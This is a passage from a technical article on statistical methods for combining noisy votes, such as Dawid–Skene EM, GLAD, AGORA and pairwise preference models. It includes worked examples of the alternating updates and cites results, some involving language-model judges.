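Even with a prior, a single best-fitting set of matrices can make the answers look too certain. Patient 3 received three votes for grade 1 and four for grade 2. The best-fitting matrices give grade 2 a 98% probability, but averaging over all plausible matrices, weighted by how well they fit, lowers this to 62%. Pullin and colleagues recommend averaging for most datasets.

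A hierarchical model can learn the prior from the voters' answers instead. It estimates a typical confusion matrix and how much voters vary around it. A voter's estimated matrix stays close to the typical one when they have given few answers, and can move further from it as they give more. If the model allows no variation, all voters share one matrix, which has only 20 free parameters when there are five possible answers. A shared matrix can correct for confusions common to all voters, but it cannot separate good voters from bad ones.

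### When some questions are harder

The models above assume that a voter is equally reliable on every question with the same correct answer. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, relaxed this assumption for two-answer questions with a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). It gives each voter i an ability αᵢ and each question j an easiness βⱼ, which is always positive:

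probability that voter i is right on question j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

A voter with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α is usually wrong. A voter with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on a question with β = 1, but only 62% of the time on a harder one with β = 0.25. EM estimates each voter's α and each question's β along with the answers.

The log-odds that voter i is right on question j are αᵢβⱼ, so this is the weight of their vote. On any one question, βⱼ multiplies all the weights by the same amount. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and we know the voters' abilities, difficulty has no effect on which answer wins. It does affect how confident we should be in that answer, and it affects the estimates of ability, because getting easy questions right is little evidence of skill.

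Whitehill and colleagues tested the effect with 50 simulated voters and 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy questions right. On the hard ones, good voters were right 95% of the time and bad voters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad voters as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then almost never fail. Its error rate fits the reverse, with about two good voters and 48 bad ones.)

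A single reliability for each voter does badly here because it averages over easy and hard questions. On average, the bad voters are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, which gives a good voter about three times the log-odds weight of a bad one. But voters disagree only on the hard questions, where a good voter should have about 18 times the weight.

GLAD is therefore most useful when difficulty varies widely and skill matters mainly on the hard questions. It also needs enough votes on each question, because it adds one unknown per question. With only three votes on a question, the estimate of β would depend heavily on its prior. The evidence from real images is less clear than the evidence from simulation. Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD only with majority vote on the real images, so its gains could have come from weighting the voters rather than from modelling difficulty.

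GLAD also assumes that voters' accuracy moves towards 50% as questions get harder, so it can't represent a trick question that most able voters get wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds separate effects for how difficult a question is, how well it separates good voters from bad, and how easy it is to guess.

### Graded ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, which the full confusion matrix ignores. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses this order to combine ratings from language models that judge the quality of texts. In AGORA, each item has a quality θ on a continuous scale. A voter has one reliability α and a threshold tₖ for each grade k above the lowest:

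probability of a rating of k or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(αθ − tₖ)))

A lenient voter has low thresholds, and a voter whose ratings barely depend on quality has an α near zero. The model has K parameters per voter instead of K(K−1), or 5 instead of 20 for five grades. When voters rate several aspects of the same item, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how they correlate and uses ratings of one aspect to improve the estimate of another.

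Ahn tested the method on news summaries, dialogue responses and English–German translations. Ten language models rated the items, and Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from them. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings:

| Material | Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
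| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three materials. This is unsurprising, since on a five-point scale it had to estimate 100 free matrix entries from 250 ratings. With all the items, it did better than the average and came close to AGORA. On the full set of dialogue responses, most of AGORA's remaining lead came from linking the rated aspects. Without those links, AGORA scored 0.718, compared with 0.717 for Dawid–Skene.

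Ahn also calculated how many items each method needs when both models are correct. This required a variant of AGORA in which quality takes only K possible levels. The measure of accuracy was the squared correlation with true quality. With many items, each method's shortfall from the best possible accuracy is about c/n, where n is the number of items and c is a constant. For five simulated judges, the constants were:

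| Grades | c for AGORA variant | c for Dawid–Skene | Items needed by Dawid–Skene relative to AGORA variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.35 | 8.37 | about 3.6 times |
| 5 | 3.81 | 45.7 | about 12 times |

With two grades, the methods need the same number of items. The ratios for three and five grades are large-sample figures for particular simulated judges. In another five-grade simulation, with more unequal judges and 2,000 to 32,000 items, Dawid–Skene's shortfall was roughly five to six times as large. Ahn ran Dawid–Skene without a prior, while AGORA penalizes extreme reliabilities. Adding pseudo-counts to Dawid–Skene might therefore close part of the gap, especially with 50 items.

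### Pairwise preferences

Some tasks ask voters which of two items is better. AI developers collect such comparisons of language model responses to train reward models, which score new responses. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate a score r for each item and a reliability c for each voter, which ranges from −1 to 1:

probability that the voter prefers item A to item B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c(r_A − r_B)))

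This is the GLAD formula with the gap between two items' scores in place of easiness, so it needs only one number per item instead of one per pair. A voter with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative c tends to prefer the worse item.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant and dividing every c by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard size. This does not determine the signs, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability produces a mirrored solution, as in two-answer voting.

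CrowdBT, an older method, assumes instead that a voter reverses their judgment with a fixed probability, however large the gap between the items. That fits people who click carelessly, while the formula above fits people who struggle only with close pairs. Shejole and colleagues compared both methods with the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all voters as equally reliable. In one dataset, voters chose the older of two faces, and in the other they chose the harder of two reading passages. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that a method puts in the right order:

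| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Voters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy with equal voters | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Accuracy of CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Accuracy of Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces is tiny, probably in part because the dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove unreliable voters. An earlier method based on the same formula reached 79.20%, so the new algorithm's main advantage there was speed (about 7 seconds instead of 83). Estimating reliability mattered much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated voters who chose at random, always picked the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. As the share of these voters rose to 44%, the Bradley–Terry model lost much of its accuracy, while the methods based on this formula held up best.

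Both datasets have an external standard, a person's age or an official reading level, but preferences between language model responses often have none. Two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong, yet this model would rate people with minority tastes as less reliable. Its success on faces and passages is therefore only indirect evidence that it would improve reward models.

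### Matching the model to the votes

The number of votes per estimated reliability is a useful guide to how detailed a model the data can support. If we knew the true answers, we could estimate a reliability of 0.8 from 20 votes with a standard error of about 0.09. Without an answer key the uncertainty is larger, so 20 votes per estimated reliability is a reasonable minimum. A model with a separate reliability for each true answer therefore needs about 100 votes per voter if there are five equally common answers, and more if some answers are rare. The thresholds below are rules of thumb based on this calculation, except the one for graded ratings, which comes from Ahn's smallest test sets. Every model in the table should have a prior.

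| Votes per voter | Possible answers | Suspected bias | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 2 or more, unordered | None in particular | One-coin |
| Fewer than 20 | 2 or more, unordered | Most voters share the same confusions | Hierarchical confusion matrices |
| At least 20 per true answer | 2 | Voters lean towards one answer | One reliability per true answer, which is also the full matrix |
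| At least 20 per true answer | 3 or more, unordered | Some true answers are harder to recognise, but no wrong answer is especially tempting | One reliability per true answer |
| Well over 20 per true answer | 3 or more, unordered | Voters favor particular wrong answers | Full confusion matrix |
| At least 20, with many votes on each question | 2 | Some questions are much harder than others | GLAD |
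| About 50 or more | Ordered grades | Some voters are lenient or harsh | Graded ratings, as in AGORA |
| At least 20 comparisons | Which of two items is better | Some voters guess or reverse their choices | Pairwise model with voter reliability |

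## Running the alternating updates

The fitting procedure is the same loop of two updates for any error model the votes can support. For the one-coin model with two equally likely answers, each update takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The steps for two answers

Call the answers 0 and 1. Let pᵢ be the current estimate of voter i's reliability, and let yⱼ be the current probability that the answer to question j is 1.

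1. Choose starting reliabilities, for example each voter's rate of agreement with the majority.
2. Turn each reliability into a weight, wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).
3. For each question, add up the weights of the voters who answered 1 and subtract the weights of those who answered 0. Call the total sⱼ.
4. Turn the total into a probability, yⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sⱼ)).
5. Give each vote a credit equal to the probability that it is correct, which is yⱼ for a vote of 1 and 1−yⱼ for a vote of 0. The voter's new reliability is their average credit.
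6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the reliabilities and probabilities stop changing.
7. Apply the assumption that excludes the mirrored solution, then choose 1 wherever yⱼ is above one half.

Steps 2 to 4 are the answer update, and step 5 is the reliability update. If one answer may be more common than the other, the updates can include θ, the share of questions whose answer is 1. Step 3 then adds log(θ/(1−θ)) to every total, and step 5 resets θ to the average of the yⱼ.

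Both updates skip missing votes. A missing vote adds nothing to the total in step 3, and the average in step 5 covers only the questions that the voter answered. A voter who answered 20 questions out of 100 and earned 18 credits has a reliability of 0.9. It is easy to divide by 100 instead, which would give 0.18 and make an expert's weight negative. If missing votes are stored as 0, it is also easy to count them as answers by mistake.

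### The formulas for confusion matrices

With K possible answers, each question has K probabilities, yⱼ(k), which add up to 1. The reliability update now re-estimates two things, the share of questions with each answer and every voter's confusion matrix:

θ(k) = average of yⱼ(k) over all questions

πᵢ(k, l) = (sum of yⱼ(k) over questions where voter i answered l) ÷ (sum of yⱼ(k) over all questions voter i answered)

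The answer update is the earlier score formula with products instead of sums of logarithms. If lᵢⱼ is voter i's answer to question j, it gives:

yⱼ(k) = θ(k) × (product of πᵢ(k, lᵢⱼ) over voters who answered question j) ÷ (the same expression summed over all K answers)

Suppose a voter answered A to one question and B to another, and the current probabilities that A is correct are 0.9 and 0.3. The voter then faced an expected 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 questions whose answer is A, and answered A to an expected 0.9 of them. So the estimate of π(A, A) is 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75, and the estimate of π(A, B) is 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. The pseudo-counts described earlier are added to the numerator and denominator of each fraction.

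### Logarithms and extreme values

The products in the answer update can become too small for a computer to store. If 1,100 voters answer a question and each vote has probability one half, the product is 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding logarithms instead avoids this, and step 3 already does so for two answers. For more than two, the update should subtract the largest logarithmic score from all the scores before exponentiating. Scores of −1000 and −1002 then become 0 and −2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, whereas exponentiating the original scores would give zero for both.

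A reliability estimate of exactly 0 or 1 causes problems that logarithms don't fix. If a voter's reliability is 1, the estimated answer to every question they voted on matches their vote, so their next reliability estimate is 1 again. If two such voters disagree on a question, both answers have zero probability and the formula divides zero by zero. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou avoid this by raising any reliability below a small number λ to λ and lowering any above 1−λ to 1−λ. Pseudo-counts are usually better because they adjust the estimates more for voters with few answers than for voters with many.

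### Why the likelihood cannot fall

Both updates maximize the same quantity. For each question, let Aⱼ be the probability of its votes if the answer is 1, and Bⱼ their probability if the answer is 0. Both depend on the reliabilities p. The joint objective that Gao and Zhou use is:

F(p, y) = sum over questions of [yⱼ log Aⱼ + (1−yⱼ) log Bⱼ + H(yⱼ)]

The first two terms are larger when the answers and reliabilities make the votes more probable. The last term, the entropy H(y) = −y log y − (1−y) log(1−y), favors uncertain answers because it is zero when y is 0 or 1 and largest when y is one half.

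With the reliabilities fixed, the slope of the bracket with respect to yⱼ is log(Aⱼ/Bⱼ) − log(yⱼ/(1−yⱼ)), which is zero when yⱼ = Aⱼ/(Aⱼ+Bⱼ). The answer update sets yⱼ to this value by Bayes' rule, so it maximizes the bracket. The bracket then equals log(Aⱼ+Bⱼ). The likelihood of the question's votes is (Aⱼ+Bⱼ)/2, so after an answer update F equals the log-likelihood plus the constant m log 2, where m is the number of questions.

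Now hold the probabilities fixed and vary the reliabilities. The entropy doesn't change. If voter i answered mᵢ questions and earned cᵢ credits, the part of F that depends on this voter is:

cᵢ log pᵢ + (mᵢ−cᵢ) log(1−pᵢ)

This is largest at pᵢ = cᵢ/mᵢ, the average credit in step 5.

So the reliability update cannot lower F, and neither can the answer update that follows. Since F matches the log-likelihood (apart from the constant) after each answer update, the likelihood cannot be lower at the end of a round than at the start. The argument carries over to confusion matrices, with K terms per question instead of two. It doesn't guarantee the highest possible likelihood, because a pair (p, y) can be the best in each argument separately while a distant pair is better still. (The paper calls F "bi-convex", but F is concave in each argument, which is why each update has a single best value.)

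### The ten-question example, round by round

The simulated votes from Baharad and colleagues are few enough to follow through every round. The correct answer is always 1. Questions with the same pattern of votes always get the same probability, so they share a row here:

| Question | Votes of Voters 1 to 5 | Majority | Probability of 1, first update | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
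| 1 and 10 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 9 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Correct answers | | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

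The starting reliabilities are the voters' rates of agreement with the majority, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The corresponding weights are 0.85, 1.39, 1.39, 0 and 0.41. On Question 2, Voters 2 and 5 answered 1 and the others answered 0, so the total is 1.39 + 0.41 − 0.85 − 1.39 − 0 = −0.44, which gives a probability of 0.39 that the true answer is 1.

Grofman and Feld proposed this weighting in 1983, and their method stops after the first answer update. In this example, it gets the same six questions right as the majority. A single pass often does much better, and in simulations by Baharad and colleagues it achieved most of the improvement over majority vote. But agreement with the majority overstates the reliability of weak voters, because each voter's own answer counts toward the majority. In a group of five people who all guess, each agrees with the majority 69% of the time.

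The reliability update starts to correct this. Voter 5 always answered 1, so this voter's new reliability is simply the average of the ten probabilities, 0.69. Voter 4 answered 1 only to Question 5, which earns a credit of 0.98. The nine votes for 0 earn 3.08 between them, and the total of 4.06 makes the new reliability 0.41. Further rounds move the estimates as follows. The last column is the probability of the whole vote table relative to its probability under the starting reliabilities:

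| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 32 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 120 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 230 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 290 |
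| Published result | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 120 |
| True values | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 65 |

In the first round, F rises from −27.60 to −26.87 with the reliability update, and then to −26.10 with the next answer update.

The reliabilities that Baharad and colleagues report as converged would still change slightly with another update. At the reported values, the ten answer probabilities average 0.96, so the next update would raise Voter 5's reliability from 0.91 to 0.96. If the updates continue, the five reliabilities approach 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 1. All ten estimated answers are correct either way.

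### How a negative weight helps

Question 8 is the last to change because Voters 2 and 3, who have the largest starting weights, both got it wrong. The table shows how much each vote adds to the log-odds on 1:

| Answer update | Voter 1 (voted 1) | Voter 2 (voted 0) | Voter 3 (voted 0) | Voter 4 (voted 0) | Voter 5 (voted 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.85 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −1.52 |
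| Second | +0.37 | −1.06 | −1.24 | +0.38 | +0.80 | −0.75 |
| Third | +0.02 | −0.78 | −1.49 | +0.94 | +1.46 | +0.15 |
| Fourth | −0.13 | −0.55 | −1.66 | +1.57 | +2.39 | +1.62 |

Voter 4's weight starts at zero and turns negative as the voter's estimated reliability falls below one half. By the third update, this voter's vote of 0 adds 0.94 to the log-odds that the answer is 1. The total is only 0.15, so without that vote the estimated answer would still be wrong.

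Negative weights also have an odd effect on Question 5, the only one on which all five voters agree. Voter 4's vote for 1 counts against 1, so by the fourth update Question 5 has a lower probability than Question 1, on which two voters dissented. Whether to trust this result depends on whether Voter 4 is usually wrong. A voter who always answers 0, for example because of a faulty form, would have cast the same votes on nine of these questions, and another 0 from that voter would be no evidence about the true answer. Separate error rates for each true answer would account for this habit, but ten questions are too few to estimate them well.

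### Why the fit beats the true reliabilities

The estimates that the updates converge to make the votes about 4.5 times as probable as the true reliabilities do, because they are chosen to fit these particular votes. For example, voter 5's true reliability of 0.92 gives ten correct answers out of ten a probability of 0.43, while a reliability of 1 makes that result certain. The true values are one of the candidates, so the best-fitting candidate can never have a lower likelihood than they do.

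The limit is overconfident, since Voter 5's estimated reliability and the probability of every answer are all 1. With the mild prior from Pullin and colleagues (eight imaginary votes per voter, 60% of them correct), the loop still gets all ten answers right, but Voter 5's reliability settles at about 0.74 and the probability for Question 8 at about 58%. These estimates are more sensible after ten questions.

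The perfect score was also partly due to luck, which is another reason not to infer a general advantage from this example. The loop ended by adopting all of Voter 5's answers, and Voter 5 happened to make no mistakes. More often than not, a voter with a reliability of 0.92 makes at least one mistake in ten questions.

### Hard answers

Several later methods keep the loop but change one part. The simplest change is to treat the most probable answer to each question as certain before re-estimating the reliabilities. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) does this with full confusion matrices, starting from the majority's answers. Its loop also maximizes F, but each y must be 0 or 1, so the entropy is zero. There are only finitely many sets of answers and the objective never falls, so the loop stops after a finite number of rounds.

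Sinha and colleagues compared hard answers with ordinary Dawid–Skene on seven datasets. They also tested a hybrid that starts with probabilities and switches to hard answers once the estimated shares of the answers have nearly settled. The speed-ups are averages over tests with different numbers of voters per question:

| Dataset | Questions | Possible answers | Speed-up with hard answers | Speed-up with hybrid | Log-likelihood lost with hard answers |
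|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult2 | 305 | 4 | 6.61 times | 2.30 times | 131 |
| BM | 1,000 | 2 | 2.69 times | 1.49 times | 15 |
| TREC2010 | 3,670 | 4 | 7.84 times | 4.39 times | 928 |
| DAiSEE | 4,628 | 4 | 6.57 times | 4.11 times | 3,790 |
| LabelMe | 589 | 8 | 7.55 times | 5.15 times | 59 |
| RTE | 800 | 2 | 3.14 times | 1.88 times | 62 |
| SentimentPolarity | 4,968 | 2 | 3.00 times | 2.40 times | 38 |

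Accuracy was similar on most of the datasets. On LabelMe, hard answers were less accurate than ordinary Dawid–Skene but clearly more accurate than majority vote, and on BM they were slightly less accurate than majority vote. Hard answers gave a lower likelihood than the ordinary method on all seven datasets, while the hybrid came close to the ordinary method's likelihood. A higher likelihood didn't always mean more accurate answers. Sinha and colleagues split a task where several labels could be correct at once into separate yes-or-no questions, and there hard answers were 94.1% accurate, compared with 88.7% for ordinary Dawid–Skene.

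Hard answers can also keep the loop from correcting the majority's mistakes. In the ten-question example, the loop stops immediately with six answers right, and full confusion matrices don't help.

The time saved is also small for most analyses. In a test on SentimentPolarity where questions arrived one at a time, ordinary Dawid–Skene took 4.40 seconds and the version with hard answers took 3.76, with accuracies of 90.9% and 90.6%. Hard answers are worth considering for very large datasets or services that must return answers immediately. Keeping the probabilities makes more sense for a one-off analysis.

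### Weights that grow more slowly

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, also use hard answers, but they replace the log-odds weight with Kp−1, where K is the number of possible answers. With two answers, the weight is 2p−1. They derived it by minimizing an upper bound on the error rate of a weighted vote. It is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight for voters near chance, but much smaller for experts:

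| Reliability | Log-odds weight | Weight of 2p−1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 |

Under this rule, five voters with a reliability of 0.6 can outvote one with 0.99, while log-odds weights would require twelve. Log-odds weights would be better if the reliabilities were known exactly. But an estimate of 0.99 often belongs to a voter whose true reliability is 0.9 and who got lucky, and weights that grow more slowly with reliability limit the effect of such errors. Li and Yu also tried their loop with log-odds weights, and that version was usually less accurate and slower on real data.

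In simulations where the one-coin model was correct, their simpler method was about as accurate as EM. It did better than EM when the model was wrong. In one simulation, a group of voters had a reliability of 0.9 on some questions and 0.6 on the rest, while another group had 0.5 and 0.7 on the same two sets. A single reliability can't describe either group, so the one-coin model was wrong, and their method made fewer errors than EM.

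A similar pattern appeared in real votes on whether the smiles in 159 photographs were genuine. The seventeen voters were right 65% of the time on average, and some were good at the images that others found hard. EM did worse than majority vote on these votes. When about 41% of the possible votes were available, Li and Yu's method had the lowest error rate of the five they compared. It was also more than 100 times as fast as the variational method they treated as the state of the art.

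On 2,665 web search results graded from 1 to 5, the method generally beat both EM and majority vote by at least four percentage points. It probably differs from EM in more than the weights, since the EM algorithm used in the comparison came from work with separate error rates for each true answer. With about 88 votes per voter and five grades, a simpler error model alone could account for some of the gain.

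The method has the same weakness as other hard loops. On the ten-question example, its starting weights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0.2 reproduce the majority's answers, so it stops there too.

### Scores for websites

Truth-discovery methods apply a similar loop to websites that make conflicting claims, such as different lists of authors for the same book. In TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, each website has a trust score t, the average confidence in its claims. In its basic form, the confidence in a claim is:

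confidence = 1 − (product of (1−t) over websites that make the claim)

The loop alternates between updating confidence in claims and trust in websites. Each website that supports a claim effectively adds a weight of −log(1−t), where t is the website's trust score. This weight is never negative. A website with a trust score of 0.5 adds 0.69, whereas its log-odds weight would be zero, and a website that is usually wrong still adds positive weight to its claims. The loop therefore can't turn a consistently wrong source into useful evidence, whereas EM did so with Voter 4.

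The scores are not probabilities of being correct either. If we use the starting reliabilities from the example as trust scores, the two answers to Question 2 get confidences of 0.92 and 0.97, which sum to more than 1. The scores can still rank competing claims, and unlike a confusion matrix, they don't require a fixed list of possible answers. The full version of TruthFinder also adjusts for claims that support one another and dampens the scores because websites may copy one another.

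### Updating without stored votes

The methods above need the whole vote table in every round. Verma, Mohajer and Touri (2025), in *Multi-Agent Fact Checking*, describe a streaming version for two equally likely answers that stores only the current reliabilities and the number of questions so far. When a question arrives, an ordinary answer update gives each vote a credit. The reliability then moves a small step towards that credit:

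new pᵢ = (1−η) × old pᵢ + η × credit

A common choice for the step size η is 1/(t+1) after t questions, which makes the reliability a running average of credits. Suppose the starting values from the example came from ten earlier questions, and the next question gets the votes 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The probability that the true answer is 1 is 0.91. Voter 1, who voted 0, gets a credit of 0.09, which lowers their reliability from 0.70 to 0.64, while Voter 5's rises from 0.60 to 0.63.

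Verma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the procedure resets whenever several reliabilities get too close to 0 or 1. The possible limits include the true reliabilities, their mirror, and points where one voter counts as always right or always wrong and everyone else's score depends on agreement with that voter. The ten-question example converges to a point of this last kind, with Voter 5 as the standard.

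Streaming suits services that must answer each question as it arrives and can't keep every vote. However, it never revises earlier answers or the credits based on them. If later questions show that a voter is unreliable, the procedure can give that voter less weight from then on, but it can't correct the earlier answers that the voter helped to decide.

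## Choosing a starting point and deciding when to stop

The alternating updates always settle down eventually, but "convergence" can mean three different things:

| Meaning | Does EM guarantee it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihood stops rising | Yes | The updates are exact |
| The estimates have the highest possible likelihood | No | Usually a good starting point |
| The answers are correct | No | A good starting point, a roughly correct error model, enough votes, and an assumption that excludes the mirrored solution |

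The likelihood never falls and, as a probability, can't exceed 1, so it must level off. Baharad and colleagues cite their companion paper, *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (2011), for a proof that the estimates settle too, almost always at a local maximum. At a local maximum, no small change to the estimates raises the likelihood, but a very different set of reliabilities may still fit the votes much better.

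### Where the updates get stuck

If every reliability starts at one half, every weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the answer update gives every answer a probability of one half. Each vote then gets half a credit, so every reliability is one half again, whatever the votes were.

Baharad and colleagues point out that this resting point is not a local maximum. To see why, suppose everyone answers every question and voter i starts at ½ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is tiny. If aᵢₖ is the agreement rate of voters i and k, one round gives approximately:

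new εᵢ = εᵢ + (sum of (2aᵢₖ−1) × εₖ over all other voters k)

Unless every pair of voters agrees on exactly half the questions, some deviations grow from round to round. In the ten-question example, starting every voter at 0.51 gives reliabilities of 0.512, 0.519, 0.523, 0.489 and 0.521 after two rounds. These already rank Voters 3 and 5 highest and Voter 4 lowest.

A program that estimates confusion matrices gets stuck in the same way when all the rows of each voter's matrix are identical. This happens if it starts by giving every possible answer the same probability on every question.

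A reliability of 0 or 1 is also a trap. A voter who reaches 1 stays there, because the estimated answers then match all their votes. Everyone else's reliability becomes their rate of agreement with this voter, and nothing changes after that. Any of the five voters in the example can become the standard in this way:

| Voter who starts at 1 | Final reliabilities of Voters 1 to 5 | Correct answers | How many times less probable the votes are than in the last row |
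|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 5 | 270 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5, 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 6 | 220 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 1, 0.3, 0.8 | 8 | 17 |
| Voter 4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 1, 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 1 | 10 | 1 |

Some of these traps hold only when a voter's starting value is exactly 1. If Voter 3 starts at 0.999 and the others start at the values in that row, Voter 3's estimated chance of error roughly doubles each round at first, and the estimates move away from the trap.

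Lower local maxima are harder to escape because small changes to the estimates don't raise the likelihood. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with EM on points that form three clusters. One run splits one cluster in two and merges the others. EM could fail in the same way on a vote table with three possible answers, with one estimated class covering two true answers while the other two classes share the third.

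### Projection, priors and several starts

In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou keep every reliability estimate within the interval [λ, 1−λ], which they call projection. This prevents estimates from getting stuck at 0 or 1. The likelihood still never falls, as long as the starting reliabilities are inside the interval. Each voter's part of the objective has a single peak, so if that peak is outside the interval, the nearest endpoint is the best value allowed. Projection makes excellent voters look slightly worse than they are, so Gao and Zhou leave it out of the final reliability update.

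They also prove that projection often makes no difference. Suppose there are m questions, the updates begin from the starting point described below, and every true reliability is between λ + 2√(log m/m) and 1 − λ − 2√(log m/m). Then, under the conditions of their main theorem, projected and ordinary EM give identical answer probabilities in every round, with probability at least 1 − C/m for some constant C. Estimated reliabilities differ from the true ones by no more than the margin of 2√(log m/m), so no estimate reaches λ or 1 − λ. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 0.06.

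Gao and Zhou suggest that this explains why ordinary EM works well in practice, where few voters are close to perfect. But the theorem doesn't give a usable value of λ. It requires λ to be at least 16√(log m/m) but less than 1/8, and even for a nearly perfect crowd, no value meets both conditions unless there are more than 200,000 questions. Rozza and colleagues used λ = 0.02.

Alternatively, pseudo-counts avoid both traps by keeping every estimate away from 0 and 1 and pushing it off one half. With the earlier prior of eight imaginary votes, if everyone starts at one half, a voter who answered ten questions rises to (5 + 4.8)/18 = 0.54 in the first round, which is enough to get the updates going.

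Neither remedy removes lower local maxima. The usual approach is to run EM from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, or the highest likelihood times prior if the model has a prior. The random starts can use prior knowledge. For example, *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the judgments of language models, draws each starting probability of a correct vote between 0.5 and 1, so a run is less likely to begin near the mirrored solution.

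### Simple starting points

In the one-coin model, starting from the majority's answers is equivalent to starting from each voter's rate of agreement with the majority. If we treat the majority's answers as correct, one reliability update sets each voter's reliability to that rate. With confusion matrices, the same update fills in each voter's whole matrix.

We can also give every voter the same starting reliability, such as 0.6. The first answer update then favors the majority's answer, more strongly when the margin is larger. A 3–2 vote gives that answer a probability of 0.60, and a 5–0 vote gives it 0.88. Baharad and colleagues found that starting with equal reliabilities led to much the same results as starting with each voter's agreement with the majority.

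If there are gold questions, each voter's score on them is a natural starting point. *Unequal Voices* (2025), a study of narratives written by language models, took the starting values for a related model from items that experts had labelled. EM can then revise those values using the remaining items. The study also used several random starts in case the expert labels led to a poor local maximum.

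### Starting from moments

Moments are averages over the vote table, such as how often two voters agree. We can calculate starting reliabilities from them without first guessing the answers.

For the one-coin model with K possible answers, Zhang and colleagues extend the three-voter formula. For each pair of voters a and b, they calculate:

N(a, b) = (K−1)/K × (agreement rate − 1/K)

If the model is correct, this is approximately (pₐ − 1/K)(p_b − 1/K). For each voter i, they find the two other voters a and b with the largest N(a, b), ignoring its sign, and set:

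pᵢ = 1/K ± √(N(i, a) × N(i, b) / N(a, b))

Like the method of Bonald and Combes, this choice avoids dividing by a number close to zero. The sign depends on whether voter i agrees with one fixed reference voter more or less often than chance. If the average estimated reliability is below 1/K, the method reflects all the estimates around 1/K. These estimates are accurate only if at least three voters are clearly better or worse than chance.

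Gao and Zhou's starting point doesn't use pairs. If θ is the share of questions whose answer is 1, a voter of reliability p answers 1 on a share M = θp + (1−θ)(1−p) of questions. Solving for p gives:

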